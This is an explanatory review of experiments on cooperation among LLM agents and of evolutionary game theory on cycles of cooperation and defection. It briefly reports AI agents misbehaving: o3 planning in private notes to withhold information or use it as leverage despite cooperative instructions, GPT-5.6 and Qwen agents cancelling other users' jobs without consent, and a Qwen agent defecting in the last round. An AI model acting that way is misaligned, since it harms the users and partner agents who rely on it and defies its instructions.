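| Version | Total active rounds, self-interested | Total active rounds, cooperative | Standard deviation between agents, self-interested | Standard deviation between agents, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 109 | 112 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Half as many questions | 106 | 108 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
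| No memory of earlier rounds | 117 | 116 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| No discussion before choosing | 133 | 143 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Same price per token for all | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

In every version where agents ran out of energy, active rounds were spread more evenly among cooperative agents than among self-interested ones. Each version had five runs, so the small differences in the totals could easily be due to chance.

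Discussion helped agents avoid choosing the same question and having to split the reward. Without it, these collisions rose from about 13 to 21 per run among self-interested agents and from 9 to 21 among cooperative ones. Yet both populations stayed active longer without discussion, because it used more energy than it saved.

When all models paid the same price per token, no agent ran out of energy or gave anything away. The two populations also earned similar amounts from questions, roughly 920 and 880 units per round. However, this version also lowered the price, by half for the small models and by two thirds for the largest, so energy became plentiful for everyone. The objective therefore made little difference when no agent needed rescuing, but this version did not test the effect of equal prices when energy is scarce.

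### Free-riding without a selfish instruction

Some models withhold resources even when nobody tells them to be selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game of 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. Agents could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. The prompts described the rules but set no goal. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

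The table shows five of the nine model versions, and the last three rows are reasoning models. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Total payoff over 15 rounds | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 708 | 186 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 721 | 72 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 660 | 30 |
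| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 597 | 53 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 554 | 144 |

None of the four conventional models free-rode, while several reasoning models did so often. Llama was the most generous model but did not earn the most. Its contributions of 18.7 tokens should have brought each agent about 51 tokens per round, but each received 47. Punishment probably explains the difference. Rewards move tokens between agents without changing the group's total, but each token spent on punishment also takes three from its target, so the group loses four. If each agent spent about one token per round on punishment, that would account for the difference.

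The Llama population contributed more than the o1-mini population and had a higher mean payoff, but its payoffs also varied more. Its standard deviation was 26% of its mean, compared with 9% for o1-mini. Agents that mostly keep their tokens have low but fairly predictable payoffs, as in a donation game where hardly anyone donates.

Totals over 15 rounds can also hide volatility. In the study, some groups became steadily more cooperative, some became less cooperative, some kept a fixed strategy, and some swung between cooperation and withdrawal.

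The models in this experiment are now old, and the link between reasoning and free-riding may not hold for current ones. Reasoning also does not necessarily make an agent bad at managing a resource, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted longest in the rich fishing environment.

### When helping costs nothing

Free-riding is profitable for the agent that does it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents each had two tasks at a time, and every task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. All agents were instructed to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

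A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers ran two further versions to find out why models completed fewer. In one, a program made all requests, so agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, a program answered all requests, so agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the 204.

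| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Gini coefficient, normal game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 0.13 |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.44 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% of the maximum output when a program answered its requests. It fell short with other agents because they did not give one another what they needed. In 39% of o3's private notes, there were plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, although the game had no market. Notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans. When the researchers paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task, o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the maximum.

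The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the normal game it answered 95% of requests and reached half of the maximum, but it reached only 17% of the maximum when a program made the requests. Having one less task should not make a willing agent less productive. The constant automatic requests may have changed its behaviour or overwhelmed it, so this version does not measure willingness alone.

Groups that completed fewer tasks also tended to share them less equally. A small total produces inequality by itself, so this pattern may not be further evidence that cooperation narrows the spread. If 12 tasks, roughly GPT-4.1 mini's total, were divided at random among ten agents, the expected Gini coefficient would be 0.44, the same as the observed value.

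### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Many agents will work for one person rather than pursue a selfish or group objective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget. In another, programmers competed for testing time before a software release, and a third involved urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two recent Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

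| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders or made joint bookings. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

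In many cases, agents sharing the computing budget did nothing, which was a bigger problem than greed. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT-5.6 and Qwen had the opposite fault, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, possibly because an agent was at least deciding which jobs to drop. Leaving other users' jobs alone can lower the total if no agent sets priorities.

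Opus 5 teams also distributed results more evenly than teams of Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. Paliskara and colleagues measured this with the Jain index, which is 1 when all users do equally well and 0.25 when only one of four achieves anything. The index equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, so a CV of 0.5 gives an index of 0.8.

The coordinator served everyone and also received everyone's requests, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. A team in which each agent had its own user but aimed to maximise the group's outcome would be a useful third condition for separating them.

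Still, the remedies suggest that divided loyalty was not the main obstacle. At the clinic, instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95% and the Sonnet 5 team from 65% to 92%, even though each agent still worked for one patient. Both teams did better than the coordinators had without those instructions. For group orders, agents often checked out before reading a message about another user's request. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with and without a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% without it.

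More communication was not always better. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without a message channel and 70% with one in the same scenarios.

### The conditions that decide the ranking

Scarcity determines whether restraint is useful. In the fishing model, taking less raises the long-run catch only if the group catches more than r/2 fish for every fish it leaves. Below that level, further restraint wastes part of the possible catch. A population that always shows the same restraint will therefore do well in some environments and badly in others, while one that adjusts its catch to the stock could do well in both.

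Generosity raises the total only if the recipient gains more than the donor gives up. Almost any delivery of surplus goods in Wang and colleagues' trading experiment met this condition. In the Energy Society, however, gifts went to the agents that earned least from them. Someone who cares about keeping every agent active may still prefer that outcome, because the gifts reduced total activity only slightly and made participation more equal.

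Agents' competence can matter more than whether they are cooperative or self-interested. In GovSim, smaller models used up the shared resource "despite good intentions", as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put it. Lacking a single fact can also greatly harm a self-interested population. In the recovering-server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, each GPT-6 Luna agent tried only to finish its own job, and 61% of jobs missed the deadline. That fell to 7% when the researchers added 69 words explaining that the failed server could recover, but only to 52% when they instead added a reminder of similar length about the existing rules.

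Shared information can also lead agents to crowd together, as it did with the simulated commuters. In a version of the server experiment in which neither server failed, the two servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds. When agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose the larger server. The ten whose requests failed then moved to the smaller one, and the eight who still had unfinished jobs moved back. Two jobs were still unfinished after three rounds. The groups finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

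A fair test of motives has to give both populations the same facts, but cooperative prompts can easily add new ones. One GovSim prompt that improved cooperation included a warning that the lake would be empty if everyone fished above a certain amount. A self-interested agent could use that warning too, since it also needs fish in later rounds.

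## What happens when the mix of agents changes

In most of these experiments, the same agents took part from the first round to the last. In real markets, owners send in new agents, and users who see that someone else's assistant earns more can switch to the same model or copy its instructions. A cooperative population that does well with fixed membership may not survive such changes.

### Mixing cooperative and selfish strategies

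Willis and colleagues studied both kinds of change with three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies as code. After each of 20 rounds, the code for a strategy receives the number of other players that cooperated, but not which ones.

The three games are the public goods game, the common-pool game and a threshold game. In the threshold game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it towards preventing a disaster. If at least half of the players contribute, everyone receives 2 units. Otherwise, the contributions are wasted. The next table, calculated from these rules, shows one round with four players.

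| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

The first two free-riders raise the total, because the group did not need their contributions. The third causes a collapse. In every mixed group, free-riders earn 1 more than contributors, so players cannot tell from their own payoffs that the group is close to collapse.

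In their first test, Willis and colleagues filled groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players with strategies from a single model and varied the share that were collective. They drew 200 groups for each mixture.

In the public goods game, the totals of Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. This may be due to how the strategies were coded. A typical collective GPT strategy contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. A typical selfish one starts by withholding and stops contributing for good after two poor rounds in a row. In a group with only these two strategies and fewer than half the players collective, all contributions would end after the first round. Gemini groups held up better because even their selfish strategies often contributed.

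In the threshold game, groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective. Groups with only collective strategies contributed too much. If everyone contributes, the group reaches 71% welfare efficiency with four players and 75% with 64. Groups needed a collective share of about 40% with Claude, 45% with GPT and 50% with Gemini to do well.

The common-pool results depended more on group size. Gemini groups of four managed the stock well in any mixture, but in groups of 64, even purely collective Gemini strategies reached only 50% efficiency. Claude and GPT groups did well at every size when all their strategies were collective.

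### Copying whatever earns most

The second test lets the mixture change by itself. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that runs on one of the three models and has either a collective or a selfish instruction. In every generation, the assistants play four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares payoffs with one other user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. If payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability of copying is

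1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus one's own and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a user copies someone with the same payoff half of the time and someone who is 0.1 ahead 52.5% of the time. This is a mild preference for success, but it acts on every user in every generation. A user who copies gets a new strategy from the chosen set, because users know which model and instruction others use but not the code. Occasional random changes keep every combination available.

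The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs per setup.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, every contribution adds one unit to the total, so welfare efficiency equals the contribution rate. Agents in groups of 64 therefore contributed only 4% of the time. The 23% in the threshold game is no better a result, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the worst possible outcome is for 31 players to contribute without reaching the threshold. In the common-pool game, the scores correspond to about 39 units per agent over 20 rounds in groups of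 four and about 10 in groups of 64.

The share of collective users poorly predicts efficiency. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength β to 4, that share fell from 56% to 12% in the four-player common-pool game, but efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had moved to selfish Gemini strategies, which manage a small stock well. Groups of 64 did badly at every selection strength tested, scoring 19%, 26% and 24% in the three games with β = 0.25, and 1%, 24% and 8% with β = 4.

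### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains the difference. A group of four is much more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of collective agents. If half of all users are collective, the chance is one in 16 for a group of four and practically zero for a group of 64. Groups without free-riders earn a lot, and other users then copy their members.

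That explanation is incomplete, because when groups form at random, collective agents' partners are on average no more cooperative than selfish agents' partners. Collective agents can therefore earn more than selfish ones only if an agent's own conduct affects its group's results enough.

Suppose some agents in the public goods game never contribute, while the others contribute in the first round and then only if everyone else did in the round before. Gemini's collective strategies are closest to the second rule. In a group of four, an agent whose three partners all follow that rule earns 40 units over 20 rounds by following it too, but only 21.5 by never contributing. If any partner never contributes, an agent that follows the rule loses half a unit in the first round and nothing later. Following the rule therefore earns more on average if more than about 30% of the population follows it.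 In a group of 64, cooperation lasts only if all 63 partners follow the rule, and the share needed rises to about 95%.

A contributor also gets back a smaller share of each unit it puts in when the group is larger. The share is half in a group of four and 3% in a group of 64. Because the multiplier stayed at 2, the experiment does not separate the effect of this smaller return from the effect of group composition.

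Letting every agent play 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results. Playing more games averages out the luck of who meets whom, so this luck seems to matter less than the lasting difference in average payoffs.

### One cycle, step by step

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) used evolutionary game theory to study how the mix of strategies changes over the long run in finite populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They included three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. The populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

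For example, suppose 100 agents play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. They all trade with one another in long relationships and rarely make mistakes, and successful strategies spread.

| Everyone plays | Payoff per round | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | Tit-for-tat | 0 alone, slightly more if there are two |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | Always cooperate | 3 |
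| Always cooperate | 3 | Always defect | 4 |

1. Among defectors, a lone tit-for-tat agent has nobody to cooperate with and earns almost exactly what they do. If a second one appears by chance, the two cooperate with each other and pull ahead.
2. Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, mistakes set off rounds of retaliation, so agents deliver only half of the time. An agent that always cooperates never retaliates. It earns 3 with each partner, and its strategy spreads.
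3. Once everyone always cooperates, nobody punishes a breach. A defector earns 4 while the others earn just under 3. The defector stays about 1 point ahead of the cooperators as its strategy spreads, although everyone's payoff is falling. When half of the agents defect, defectors earn 2.0 and cooperators 1.0. When all do, they earn nothing.

The population is richest just before it collapses. An experiment that covers only the third stage would record a high mean with no spread or volatility. Several short experiments started at different stages would produce very different results, even though each looked steady.

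The long-run average depends on how long each stage lasts. Imhof and colleagues found that a population can spend almost all of its time playing tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) added a fourth strategy, which does the opposite of tit-for-tat, and found that a population of 100 spent 61.9% of its time in universal defection. The population was slow to leave that state because a single tit-for-tat agent had only a 1.3% probability of taking over a population of defectors, barely more than the 1% expected from chance alone. It left unconditional cooperation more easily because even a single defector had an advantage.

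### Steadiness and resistance to entry

A population is steady if its outcomes vary little while its membership stays the same. It resists entry if a newcomer with another strategy earns less than the residents do, so nobody has a reason to copy the newcomer. A population of unconditional cooperators is perfectly steady but does not resist entry.

Agents that use win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation with each other and resist defectors when c is small relative to b. Each agent repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and changes its move if its partner defected. Two such agents recover from a mistake within two rounds, so with b = 4 and c = 1 they earn close to 3 per round, like unconditional cooperators. A permanent defector can exploit one of them only every other round, so it averages 2 per round. A population of these agents therefore has nearly the same mean and spread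 of outcomes as a population of unconditional cooperators, but a single defector would earn less than the agents around it in the first population and more in the second.

This protection holds only if the cost is less than half of the benefit, because the defector earns b/2 per round and the residents earn b − c. When Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common at low cost, holding the population 26.0% of the time compared with 10.9% for permanent defection. At a higher cost, win-stay, lose-shift held the population 7.8% of the time and permanent defection 26.6%.

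No strategy is permanently safe from invasion if newcomers can use any strategy. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that every strategy in the repeated game is open to indirect invasion, in which the spread of one new strategy allows another to invade. For instance, if agents make no mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn as much as the tit-for-tat agents around them, so they can become common by chance. Defectors that would have failed before can then succeed.

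Wang and colleagues compared their two populations only with fixed membership, so the smaller spread among prosocial agents does not show how they would cope with a proself newcomer. The coin-dividing game of Piche and colleagues suggests that such a newcomer could be dangerous, because a greedy agent paired with a cooperative one earned slightly more than cooperative agents earned with one another. Users who copied the highest earner would have switched to the greedy agent.

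### One late shortfall

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested how a cooperative group copes with a single different member. Six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed all savings with a known probability. An equal split requires 20 units from each agent, or 2 per round. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%.

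In groups of identical models, four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. At zero risk, when the money bought nothing, GPT-5.6 Luna kept everything but the other four still contributed. Huynh and colleagues regard the equal split as a default rather than a response to the stakes. When they also told each agent that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%. With this instruction, only Luna contributed little at low risk and the full share at high risk.

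Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game, and almost every agent contributed exactly 2 units per round. When an agent based on Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the others no time to react. The five Gemini agents then provided 100 units in total and the Qwen agent 18, so the pool ended 2 units short.

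Groups of Claude agents coped with the same newcomer because they contributed slightly more than they needed to. If five Claude agents each contributed their average of 20.9 units, they and one Qwen agent would provide about 122 units. The extra unit per agent looks wasteful in a group with fixed membership and would lower its measured efficiency, but it helps protect the group from a shortfall when membership can change.

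At a 90% risk of catastrophe, each of the six agents keeps 20 units if the group succeeds. If the group falls 2 units short because of the Qwen agent, each Gemini agent can expect to keep 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2. The Qwen agent's action lowers its own expected payoff by almost 18 units, but users who compared only these six agents would copy it because its payoff is still the highest in the group.

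Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread if users imitated higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picked a model at random. When they drew the groups from a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. In a larger population, users can compare the top earner in a failed group with members of successful groups, who kept ten times as much.

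Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population helped cooperation when each game kept six players. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, which kept 512 users, larger games did cooperation much harm. Together, these results suggest that cooperation has the best chance when agents interact in small groups and users compare results across many groups. Huynh and colleagues also cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), in which prompts became uncooperative when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when groups did. The evidence for Gemini's advantage is less general, because the favoured model changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate.

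### Prosperity and instability

Newcomers to a market may copy a successful agent's contacts as well as its strategy. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) simulates this with 100 agents that either cooperate with all their partners or defect against all of them. At every step, a random agent leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer chooses a role model, usually one with a high payoff, and almost always adopts its strategy. It then links to each of the role model's partners with probability q.

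In the main example, the benefit is three times the cost. At q = 0.6, cooperators live in many small, separate clusters. A defector can ruin its own cluster but has difficulty reaching others, so cooperation is stable. But with so few links, agents trade little and the population is poor. At higher values of q, cooperators form one dense network and trade much more, but a defector that gets in can exploit many agents, and many could imitate it. Complete takeovers were about a hundred times as frequent at q = 0.75 as at 0.6. When q is close to 1, everyone is connected to almost everyone else and defectors dominate.

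Long-run average prosperity was highest near the value of q at which takeovers were most frequent. Near that value, defectors dominated only briefly, and cooperators quickly rebuilt the network. An operator who wanted the most total prosperity over a very long time might therefore accept frequent collapses. An agent that needed a steady income, or could go bankrupt in a bad period, would be better off in the poorer but more stable network.

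The number of links was also a late sign of trouble, because defectors spread rapidly while the network was still dense, and it broke up only after they had taken over. In a market of AI agents, the number of active trading relationships might likewise stay high until most agents had stopped delivering.

Cavaliere and colleagues gave their agents no way to drop a partner, which makes dense networks especially dangerous. Their measure of prosperity also rises with the number of links, because each link between cooperators adds a profitable exchange at no extra cost. Dense networks would have less of an advantage if agents could handle only a few trades at once.

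### When the stakes change too

The games so far have fixed payoffs. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014), players can also change how much they give and receive, and successful changes spread in the same way as successful strategies. The simulations begin with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. In the main example, each further unit of cost brings 1.25 units of benefit, so B = 1.25C + 1.75. The next table, calculated from this formula, also shows how often generous tit-for-tat can forgive a defection before defecting becomes profitable.

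| Cost, C | Benefit, B | Gain when both cooperate | Highest safe rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 30% |

At first, most players cooperate, so those with higher stakes earn more and the stakes rise. But the cost of cooperating grows faster than the benefit in percentage terms, which makes defection more tempting and leaves fewer cooperative strategies that can keep defectors out. Defection eventually takes over, and the average payoff often falls below its starting level, even though mutual cooperation would now be worth more than ever.

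Larger trades need not undermine cooperation. Doubling the number of units in a trade doubles both the cost and the benefit, so their ratio stays the same. Stewart and Plotkin also found that cooperation remains stable if the benefit rises while the cost does not. Cooperation is at risk when returns diminish and partners who trust each other keep adding exchanges worth only slightly more than they cost.

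### What the simulations leave out

Players in Willis and colleagues' simulations cannot identify a free-rider, talk to it or leave it, and each of these abilities can change the result. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, where agents knew their neighbours and could refuse their offers, trade held up well as defectors arrived. Copying successful agents does not always undermine cooperation. It did not in the Claude populations in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where donors could see how recipients had treated others.

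The strategies are also fixed, so an agent cannot revise its rules when they fail. An agent that consults a language model in every round could adapt more, but the agents in Huynh and colleagues' experiment adapted little. They made the most profitable choices in only 186 of 1,000 games against simple programmed partners, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal split that they tended to make anyway. The five models tested may not be typical, and more capable ones may respond better to their partners.

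Real users also choose assistants for reasons other than payoff. They may be loyal to a brand or find switching inconvenient, and they often don't know what other people's assistants earn. Willis and colleagues intend the simulation to show where imitation leads, not how quickly. If users reconsidered their choice once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years. A market could remain cooperative for a long time even if imitation were slowly eroding cooperation, giving its operator time to introduce reputations or smaller groups.
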